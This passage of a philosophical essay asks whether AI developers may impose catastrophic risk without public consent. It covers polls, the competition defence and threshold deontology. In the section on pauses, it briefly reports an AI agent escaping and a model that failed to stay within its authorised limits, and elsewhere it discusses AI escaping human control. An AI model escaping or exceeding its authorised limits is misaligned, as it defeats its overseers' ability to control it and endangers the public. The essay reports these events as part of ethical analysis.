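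A few people might have a claim to compensation. If a ban were so broad that it took ordinary AI tools away from one small firm while its competitors kept theirs, that firm would be in much the same position as the driver. A specialist who was too old to retrain and could do no other work might also have a claim, although Nozick offers this extension of the principle only tentatively. Governments might also decide to pay developers to stop, even though they didn't owe them anything, because it was quicker than fighting them in court.

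Nozick's remarks on blackmail suggest why the sum should stay small. Buying bread from you leaves me better off than if you did not exist, but paying you not to hurt me does not. He thinks a person who sells his restraint may charge only for what he gives up by holding back, not counting the payment he hoped to extract. A company that drew up plans for a lethal system just to be paid for abandoning them would give up nothing by doing so, and we would not owe it compensation.

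## Has the public consented to the risk, and could it?

A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation, even if it has a 1% chance of killing her. The same cut without her agreement is an assault, however much good it does her. Quinn's and Woollard's arguments explain why consent makes this difference. If a person's body is her own, she can let other people do things to it that would otherwise wrong her. So if the public had agreed to the risks of advanced AI, developers could accept every premise of the argument against them and still reject its conclusion.

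But consent is valid only if the person has adequate information and is free to refuse, and it covers only what they agreed to. Suppose a passenger tells Häggström's taxi driver to jump the opening bridge. The passenger's consent is not valid if the driver put the chance of a fatal crash at one in a million while believing it was one in a hundred, or if he had threatened to leave the passenger on the motorway at night. If the passenger agreed to one jump, the driver may not attempt five. The passenger also cannot consent on behalf of the other people in the car.

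### Why developers cannot get everyone's consent

The taxi driver can ask everybody in the car. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, when deciding whether to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. They would not all have agreed anyway. If only one person in a million refused, that would still be 8,000 people.

Giving each of those people a veto would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people, and Häggström thinks this would stop the technical progress that made societies rich. But he also cites Hansson's view that a procedure without a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

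If the stakes of AI justified giving each person a veto over it, the same reasoning would justify a veto over anything else with a small chance of killing everyone, including attempts to prevent other disasters. If a plan to deflect an asteroid could go wrong, one objector could block it and leave everyone to die in the impact. So unanimous consent is too much to demand. Developers may still need some other kind of permission. A surgeon isn't entitled to try an experimental procedure on a sleeping patient just because he cannot ask her.

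### Is using AI a way of agreeing?

In *Objection 1*, part of an essay for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) argues that using AI is not the same as giving informed consent to what the companies are doing. She is answering people who cite figures such as ChatGPT's 100 million active users two months after its launch as proof that the public agrees. Many users know little about the downsides of AI, such as the energy demand that led Google and Microsoft to back away from their climate pledges. Many also feel they have no choice. Samuel says she would not be on X if her job did not seem to require it. And liking a translation tool does not mean endorsing the attempt to build a general system that surpasses humans.

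Professional pressure does not usually cancel consent, since most people who take a job for the money have still agreed to do it. The appeal to ignorance is also weaker than it was in 2024, because the heads of the companies now warn about the danger in public. The point about what users have agreed to is much harder to answer. Buying a company's product does not mean agreeing to everything the company does, just as a driver who buys petrol has not agreed to let the oil company drill under her house, let alone under her neighbour's.

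People who don't use AI are also exposed to its risks. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports on a poll by Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, which found that 65% of Spaniards, 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons use a chatbot every week. Even if weekly use counted as consent, most people in the United States and Britain would not have consented.

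### What people would agree to

Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree if she could. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Charles Fried's claim that people would accept normal risks from one another relies on the same idea, and one could use Bostrom's models to argue that people alive today would accept a gamble on advanced AI.

But people would not all give the same answer, because the old and the sick have more to gain from haste than the young do. Asking what people would choose if they did not know their own age or health, a device John Rawls made famous, could produce a single answer. Yet if a patient refuses an operation, a doctor may not perform it on the grounds that she would have agreed had she not known who she was. Hypothetical consent is a way of respecting people who cannot speak for themselves, and most of the public can. For small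 children and people not yet born, an estimate of what they would accept may be the best anyone can do.

Hansson's test of a fair system of risk-taking requires that each person exposed to the risk benefits, whether or not they have agreed to it or would agree if asked. A large total benefit is not enough. An office worker in Madrid may get useful help from a chatbot every day, while a farmer in a village without electricity gets none and would die in the same catastrophe. The developer may say that new medicines will eventually reach the farmer, but so far the farmer bears the risk with only the hope of a benefit. Häggström expects that even successful AI development would wreak havoc in the labour market, so some people may be worse off even if nothing goes wrong.

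A company could improve the exchange, for instance by binding itself to share its profits or to supply medicines at cost. But a company that profits from the bargain is a poor judge of its fairness, so the people at risk, or their representatives, need a part in deciding whether the terms are good enough.

### Which public would have to decide?

Democratic authorization means approval of a risk by a fair collective procedure, in place of each person's consent. Governments give it when they license power stations or raise speed limits, and the decision binds citizens who voted the other way. Häggström thinks AI companies need this kind of collective consent, partly because their plans would transform society even if nobody died. He says getting it would take elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition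 was met.

Altman seems to have once considered something similar. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he were not involved, he would want to know why the people who were got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* says OpenAI never did this, and lists board members who are mostly current and former executives.

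The issue has since entered American politics. Just before the November elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters in a new study opposed companies building superintelligent systems. But even if the elections had been only about this issue, Americans could have decided only for themselves, and they are about 4% of the world's population. Similarly, if French voters approve a nuclear power station and an accident sends radioactive dust into Germany, the Germans can complain however large the French majority was.

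Samuel quotes an old Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. No worldwide electorate exists, so the nearest substitute is a treaty between governments. Many governments do not answer to voters, so their signatures would not show that their people accepted the risk. A treaty would still be much better than a decision by one company, because people outside the company would have the power to refuse.

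Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, a developer needs a kind of permission to go ahead that nobody needs to hold back. A supporter of rapid development could object that holding back affects the whole world too. Someone in Kenya may die of a disease that AI would have cured, and nobody asked her either. She should certainly have a say, but a developer whose system escapes control kills people, while countries that hold back only allow her death.

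Children cannot vote, and there are more than two billion of them. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation on a child who needs it, but they may not put the child's life at risk mainly for other people's benefit. So parents who vote for a risky AI programme speak for their children only if the children can expect to gain enough from it. Future generations cannot vote either. If everyone dies, there will be no later generations to complain that nobody consulted them, but if humanity survives and permanently loses control, many generations will live under a decision they had no part in.

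### May a majority accept a lethal risk for a minority?

Suppose everyone on Earth votes in a referendum, and 60% vote to accept a 1% chance of extinction. The other 3.2 billion people lost, but they had an equal vote, and in an ordinary election that would be a good reason for them to accept the result.

Majority approval is a much less convincing justification when the risk is extinction. By Quinn's reasoning, a person's body is hardly his own if other people's votes can settle what happens to it. Yet majorities do legitimately impose some lethal risks. When a country raises its speed limit, some people who opposed the change will die in crashes. But opponents can also expect some benefit from faster roads, and the added risk to each of them is small. Those who survive can campaign to restore the old limit. The chance to reverse a decision is one of the main reasons for outvoted people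 to accept it, and no one would have that chance after an extinction.

The majority in this referendum would at least share the danger, which makes the vote better than one in which a city puts a toxic dump in its poorest district. But people who share a danger may still stand to gain very different things from it. One could reasonably hold that a fair vote raises the level of risk developers may impose, but not without limit. Public approval might permit risks on the scale we tolerate from other industries, but a 1% chance of killing everyone is far above that scale.

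### Did anyone vote on electricity?

Inventors have rarely asked the public for permission, and nobody held a referendum on the printing press, the telegraph or the internet. Defenders of innovation often repeat a remark, dubiously attributed to Henry Ford, that if he had asked his customers what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. Samuel replies that consulting the public was very hard before mass communication, and that these inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity. When a technology did pose such a threat, she says, governments tried to set up global oversight, as in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

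The treaties are weaker precedents than she suggests. States negotiated them after building nuclear and biological weapons, and nobody consulted the public before the nuclear test of 1945. The treaties show that governments can restrict a dangerous technology after it exists, which may be too late for a system that its makers cannot control. Her example of the Asilomar conference of 1975 fits better, since researchers organized a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But the scientists restrained themselves, and the public had no vote.

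Samuel's other reply does not depend on a precedent. Earlier inventors did not ask permission, but that does not prove they were entitled to go ahead without it, and the case for asking gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse. Voters would not have to understand how the systems work. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit, told Samuel that policymakers should ask voters what direction they want society to go in, rather than take detailed solutions from them.

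### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public approval is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

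Signatories disagree about how to describe the Statement. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher in Sydney, wrote in Asia Times that it is an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023. Stuart Russell, another signatory, says it is not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but leaves out the second. Under the Statement, a system that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it.

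Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, hesitated over that second condition. He supports the right kind of global prohibition until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. But he had not signed the Statement, mainly because he wanted to work out what kind of public support to require for technology that is otherwise safe, especially if that support has to go beyond normal democratic decision-making. He said he might still sign.

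His question is a good one because the argument from consent depends on there being a risk. If a system posed no serious danger, its developer would not need the public's permission to put people at risk. The public might still want a say over such a large change to work and politics, but ordinary elections and laws could provide that. However, "safe" in practice means safe enough. Scientists can estimate that a system has one chance in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide whether everyone else should have to live with that chance. So the public needs a say in how small the risk must be before the first condition counts as met.

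### What people say when pollsters ask

The institute published a poll alongside the Statement. Bryson Gillette Insights surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted developers to build advanced AI "as quickly as possible", and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

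The poll does not establish the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. Roughly 30% of the respondents seem to have chosen neither of those positions on superhuman AI, and people with no firm opinion are not opponents. The institute also had a stake in the result. Even so, given the 64% figure, the companies are far from having strong public support for what they are doing.

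Public First, a British firm, ran a newer poll for POLITICO in six countries on 13–15 September 2026. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that the firm questioned 2,094 adults online in France, and more than 2,000 in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and Spain. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause work on more advanced systems to reduce the risks, or that the work should continue to gain significant benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% preferred a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% preferred to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a majority for a pause, but only Britain reached 51% when rounded, and with a margin of error of 2.2 points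 the true share there could be slightly less than half.

Respondents were more united about the danger. In each country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12% thought it almost certain. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48.3% wanted a pause, so at least 14% of the French sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may knowingly accept the risk. Others may have had no view on a pause or not taken the word "moderate" very seriously.

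Respondents were also asked whether they would let their country fall behind in AI if its approach were safer and more responsible. About 53% of Britons and Canadians said they would. The French split almost evenly, with 42.6% prepared to fall behind and 40.2% wanting to keep up even if that meant taking risks. In France, 50.3% of men wanted to keep up, compared with only 31% of women. If French men had decided alone, they would have accepted a risk on behalf of women that most women did not choose.

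Other surveys found more favorable views of AI. Gallup found that adults with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop. In the Mandate survey, 50% of Americans said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. More than 40% in several European countries were neutral or undecided.

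These results are compatible, because people can like AI tools without accepting a chance of extinction. They do count against Truthdig's claim that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote on it. But none of the polls is a collective decision. People answered in a few minutes, without a campaign or a debate, and knew that nothing would follow directly from their answers. The extinction question was also put only to people in six rich Western countries, which leaves out most of the people at risk. The polls are still good evidence against any developer's claim that the public has already consented to the risk.

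### Has any government given permission?

The lack of a law against a developer's work does not show that the public has consented to the risk, even if, as the developer might say, elected governments speak for the public. Legislators may not have noticed the danger, they may disagree about how to deal with it, or companies may have lobbied them to do nothing. And a deliberate decision not to forbid something is different from approving it. Most countries allow people to break promises to their friends, for example, but that does not mean voters have authorized it.

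Politicians sometimes consider a rule and reject it. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected new guardrails for AI in September 2026 because he thought they would benefit China. An elected president's decision counts for more than silence, but his reason concerned a rival country, not how much risk Americans would accept. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill for frontier AI in 2024 and two years later asked officials for new proposals, including a possible "kill switch". Neither decision shows whether Californians accepted the risk, because nobody asked them. When researchers asked people in 11 countries about oversight in spring 2024, majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI.

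The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to an official decision. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes the accord as a voluntary agreement under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

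The accord does not authorize the risk, because it covers how companies should supervise their work, not whether they may build systems that could kill everyone. Authorization also requires that somebody be able to say no, and a voluntary agreement leaves that power with the companies. Even a binding version would have come from one government, which cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in India or Brazil. The accord does add to what the six companies owe, because they have made a public promise. If one drops its controls to keep up with a rival, people can complain that it both broke its word and endangered them.

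## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

A developer might concede that its systems could kill people and that the public never agreed to the risk, but argue that stopping would protect nobody because a competitor would build the same kind of system, perhaps with less care.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who hesitated over the Statement on Superintelligence, gave an unusually candid version of this defence in November 2025. He was explaining in an essay why he had moved from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to Anthropic. He thinks the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also denies that new medicines and economic growth currently justify developing superintelligence, and thinks even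 a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned how to build it safely. The only kind of justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it anyway.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument that someone else would build it anyway excuses everyone who makes it. In the bad version, a person joins the race because it will happen regardless and he wants to be part of the action. The better version is that a careful company can do things outsiders can't, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, publishing what it finds, setting standards that others copy, and warning governments with some authority. Carlsmith thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody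 would allow any of these companies to build superintelligence yet.

### A killer with a ready replacement

Frances Howard-Snyder's case of the two assassins, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests whether having a replacement ready changes what a person has done. Sassan, an assassin, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and knows he could shoot Baxter instead, but he wants Victor dead and fires. Victor would almost certainly have died whatever Sassan did, yet it is hard to imagine a clearer case of killing. Howard-Snyder doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing matters morally, so she has no motive to make it seem clearer than it is.

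The case counts against the test that a person does harm only if the harm would not have happened without him. So does Howard-Snyder's other example, in which an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability doesn't make Franz's conduct less wrong. So a developer whose system kills people has done harm, even if a competitor's system would have killed them instead.

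If Baxter would have fired a moment later, Sassan arguably did make a difference, because he killed Victor sooner. Howard-Snyder rules this out by changing the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same instant. AI companies can rarely be replaced that quickly. If a leading developer stopped and its nearest competitor needed six months to catch up, everyone would live six months longer even if the competitor's system then killed them, and safety researchers would have six more months to prevent those deaths.

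Frances Kamm's account of letting die gives the developer a better argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks letting die can be more acceptable than killing partly because the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, and that some killings share this feature. Victor's killing may be one of them, since he would have lived only if Sassan had dealt with Baxter. The public's position is different, because if competitors have a 20% chance of killing everyone, people have an 80% chance of surviving without the developer's help. If the developer's system then kills them, they have probably lost lives they would otherwise have kept.

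### Many hands

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of an essay he first published in 1975, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that almost any wicked act could be defended this way, because there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer. Yet the argument is hard to refute for people who judge acts by their results, as Glover does. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that consequentialists, who hold that only results matter, can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, so they seem unable to condemn any one of many acts that together turn out terribly.

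Glover responds by considering the side effects of each choice. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to keep up a constant deception that may spread to the rest of his life. Most of these points apply more strongly to AI companies, since the world would notice if a frontier developer gave up a business worth billions because it was too dangerous. But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

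Glover also thinks we underestimate what he calls spirals. When people start to sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, which frightens still more people. An AI race can work the same way, because each company that speeds up gives the others a reason to hurry. One company's withdrawal might start a spiral in the opposite direction, though Glover concedes we can seldom tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

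Small contributions to harm also count. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice what any one bandit has taken, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that we should hold each bandit responsible for his fraction of the harm, rather than for none of it. Similarly, if AI companies make 100 decisions that each set safety researchers back by only three days, the researchers lose about ten months.

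That principle does not cover cases of pure replacement, in which the total harm is the same whether or not a particular person joins in. Derek Parfit addressed these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two gunmen shoot you at the same moment and either bullet would have killed you. Neither gunman makes you worse off, because the other would have killed you anyway. Parfit held that they harm you together, because they are the smallest group of people who could all have acted differently and left you alive. Limiting the group to the smallest one excludes passers-by whose conduct had nothing to do with your death. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. If three companies each build a lethal system and any one system would have been enough to cause the harm, none of the companies is excused because the other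 two would have caused it anyway.

### The careful entrant

Parfit's principle is less useful against Carlsmith's claim that Anthropic makes a difference for the better. Suppose that existing companies have a 20% chance of killing everyone. A careful company joins them, publishes its safety methods and persuades the others to use them. The chance that the existing companies' systems kill everyone falls to 13%, but the new company's systems have a 5% chance of doing so. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the total risk falls from 20% to 18%.

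If the others copy only a few of its methods and hurry to keep up, the risk from them falls only to 16%, and the total rises to 21%. The table also includes a company that never trains a frontier model and spends its money on safety research and campaigning.

| What the careful company does | Risk from rivals | Risk from its own systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out and does nothing | 20% | 0% | 20% |
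| Joins, and rivals become much safer | 13% | 5% | 18% |
| Joins, and rivals become slightly safer | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| Stays out and works on safety | 17% | 0% | 17% |

An entrant makes people safer only if it lowers the risk from its rivals by more than it adds. If the total risk rises to 21%, the entrant's good intentions may affect how much we blame it, but it has no defence based on competition. If the total risk falls to 18%, that defence is much stronger.

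Foot's rescuers may not run over the man on the road, because he would die for the benefit of five others. The successful entrant does not sacrifice anyone in this way. The same eight billion people are at risk whether it joins or not, and each becomes two percentage points less likely to die. Bernard Williams describes a closer case, in which a traveller arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners. If he shoots one of them himself, the soldiers will free the rest. If he chooses by lot, each prisoner's chance of death falls from certainty to one in 20.

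Williams said only that it wasn't obvious the traveller should accept. Glover thinks he should, and criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may enter the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Someone who follows that principle in the prisoners' case avoids killing anyone himself, but 19 more people die than if he had accepted. Glover also points out that the principle relies on the distinction between acts and omissions, which he distrusts. Anyone who accepts the distinction therefore needs another answer to the entrant.

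One answer is to give extra weight to the harm the entrant does. If doing harm is twice as hard to justify as allowing it, the 5 points of risk that the entrant adds count as 10, more than the 7 points it removes. Any weight above 1.4 gives the same result. But we would reason this way if the 5 points fell on one group and the 7 points benefited another. Here both changes affect the same people, and it would be strange to protect them from a developer in a way that leaves them more likely to die.

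The constraint still has some force when an entrant makes everyone safer. Unruh's ambulance case suggests that a new danger can still wrong people whose overall risk has fallen, and the constraint also protects their authority over what others do to them. A surgeon who would improve a conscious patient's odds must still ask first and choose the safest treatment that will work. So even in the 18% case, the entrant should seek public approval, and it should not join if it could lower the risk to 17% from outside. Carlsmith similarly says that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead.

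The constraint is therefore much weaker here than in Foot's case, because nobody is being sacrificed to save anyone else. If a developer does make everyone safer, and has no less dangerous way of doing so, people at risk would find its defence hard to reject. Lowering the risk by two percentage points means 160 million fewer expected deaths, and some would say this justifies the developer's choice as the lesser evil even if the constraint applied in full.

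### How could a developer know?

The good case and the bad case differ by only three percentage points in how much safer the rivals become. Respected estimates of the whole risk differ by more than that, so no company can honestly claim to have measured the difference. It can look for signs, such as whether rivals adopt its safeguards or bring forward their own releases after it launches a model. But these signs are ambiguous, because a rival might adopt a safeguard because its customers asked for it, or might have brought its release forward anyway.

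The people who interpret the signs also tend to benefit from one answer. Carlsmith points out that employees who own shares in an AI company lose money when it chooses safety over sales, and that its leaders usually have both the most shares and the most influence. He plans to accept shares himself for now, partly so he can give money away, and may give them up later. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, warns more generally that if people came to believe a bad act is permissible when it makes no difference, they would use this to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour.

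A developer that relies on the defence should therefore publish its reasoning about how it affects competitors, let people with no stake in the company examine that reasoning, and say in advance what evidence would persuade it to leave the race. Otherwise the company could use the defence to justify continuing whatever happened, because it could cite rivals' recklessness as evidence that the world needed a careful company and take credit for any care they showed. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for the company that depends on it doing good things that would cripple its business.

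### Is restraint futile?

Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, not Anthropic, has said that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its aims were merely uncertain, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. Announcing one might frighten governments into acting and persuade other companies to stop, or people might laugh at it and carry on.

Anthropic's policy on pausing development now depends partly on its competitors. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change is reasonable if a pause by a company without a clear lead would only leave development to less careful companies. But at most one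 company can be well ahead of all the others. If every company adopted this rule, none would have to pause in a close race, whatever their tests had found.

But companies have held back since then. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused more broadly in September after another escape by one of its agents. The company then abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

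These decisions show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that one company's pause slows another, because each company was responding mainly to problems with its own systems. Competitors also kept launching models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A pause still has some value even if nobody copies it. In the invented example, the careful company could remove its own 5 points of risk by stopping. To prove that stopping would be futile, it would have to show that the risk from its rivals would then rise by at least as much.

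A better test came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. So a step by one company led its main rival to promise the same. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and promising to do so doesn't commit either company to slowing down.

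These responses also bear on an objection Carlsmith considers, that if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every company to follow, which is to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Carlsmith replies that some companies, and some that might enter the race, say they would go ahead regardless of what anyone else did. Their decisions aren't linked to Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't expect them to hold back if it does. Glover makes a similar point about a state that disarms because it would be good if all states did, and is then destroyed because no other state follows.

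Carlsmith's reply is convincing about companies that would never stop, but it gives Anthropic no reason to race against a company that would stop if Anthropic did. If Altman and Musk meant what they said in September, their companies may be willing to do so. The comparison with disarmament is also imperfect, because a state that disarms alone may cease to exist, which is a greater loss than the business a company loses by stopping alone.

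It would also be unfair for a company to race ahead while a competitor pauses to fix dangerous faults, because the competitor then loses more by pausing. Glover says that a man who stops helping to push a car makes the work harder for everyone else, while a person who doesn't bother to vote adds nothing to other voters' burden, and he sees unfairness only in the first case. Pomona College replies that someone who cares about fairness may object to both. Racing ahead resembles the first case, so it is unfair on either view.

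### What developers who plead competition owe

Sassan could have turned his gun on Baxter. Since he didn't try to stop Baxter, he can hardly defend himself by saying that Victor was doomed anyway. An AI company can lawfully do the equivalent by asking governments to stop everyone at once, including itself. Carlsmith, who supports such restraint, thinks Anthropic should be ready to join the right kind of effort.

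A developer that uses competition as an excuse has a stronger duty than most people to support a binding agreement. An outsider who ignores a proposed treaty fails to help prevent a danger that others created, whereas the developer is creating some of the danger itself. Its excuse is that nobody can make its competitors stop, so if it lobbies against rules that would stop them, it helps keep that excuse true. It can therefore use this defence only if it supports a binding agreement, even when money is short.

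A company that fears less careful rivals needs rules those rivals can't ignore, so signing a voluntary accord isn't enough. It should say publicly that it would stop if the others had to, accept inspections of its data centres, and give governments evidence of danger even when that evidence would hurt sales. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, but a national law would not bind companies abroad. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which gives American companies an obvious opportunity to ask for more. Carlsmith wrote in his essay that he would plausibly push harder for regulation than Anthropic did, though he did not know the details of its lobbying.

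The duty does not extend to every treaty. Carlsmith worries that restricting AI could concentrate power in very few hands. A company could reasonably oppose an agreement that let one government build superintelligence in secret while forbidding everyone else to build it, but the company should then say what terms it would accept. If governments adopted and enforced an agreement on those terms, the company could no longer say that someone else would build the system anyway.

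## Can very high stakes justify breaking the rule against doing harm?

Suppose a developer admits that its system might kill people, that the public never agreed to this, and that no competitor is about to build the same thing. The developer could still argue that the system would do so much good that breaking the rule against doing harm is justified.

Absolutists think breaking the rule is always wrong, however high the stakes. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). In a stock example from that entry, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten people, or a thousand, or a million, unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many people would find a morality absurd if it forbade the torture even to save a million lives.

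The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued that very high stakes can justify breaking the rule in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission that had largely defended the security service's past methods of interrogating terrorist suspects. Moore calls himself a threshold deontologist. As Larry Alexander explains the view in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once it would save enough people. AI companies promise both to prevent horrible outcomes and to make people quite well off, and Alexander says the exception applies especially to acts that do the first.

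The constraint still matters above the threshold. Johnson (2020), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, distinguishes infringing a constraint from violating it. Someone who kills one person to save a million infringes the constraint against killing, but if the killing is permissible, she doesn't violate it. She still has a reason to look for a less harmful way to save the million, and arguably owes something to the victim's family.

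### A formula for the threshold

Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), propose mathematical functions for deciding when someone may infringe a constraint. The threshold can be a fixed amount, a multiple of the harm done, or both, and one simple formula covers all three. An act that does harm is permissible only if

B > K + mH

where

- B is the harm we expect the act to avert,
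- H is the harm we expect it to do,
- K is a fixed amount that B must exceed however small H is,
- m is the number of times more that harm done counts than harm averted.

We can measure all of these except m in deaths. If K is 0 and m is 1, only the totals matter, as many consequentialists believe. If K is 1,000 and m is 1, killing one person is permissible only if it saves more than 1,001. If K is 0 and m is 10, the killing has to save more than ten. For an absolutist, saving any number of lives is not enough to justify it. Philosophers speak of a sliding scale when the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby.

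When the possible harm is a global catastrophe, the multiplier matters far more than the fixed amount. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so adding a thousand or even a million to the threshold barely changes it. If the multiplier m is 10, however, the developer has to avert more than four billion expected deaths, so it needs more than a 50% chance of saving everyone.

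The system can save everyone only if something else would otherwise kill them. Let b, the baseline risk, be the chance that something else would, and suppose that the system either works and removes this risk completely, or fails and kills everyone. If p is the chance that it fails, the developer needs (1 − p)b to be greater than mp, so p must be below b/(m + b). The table gives the highest chance of failure a developer could justify.

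| Baseline risk | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

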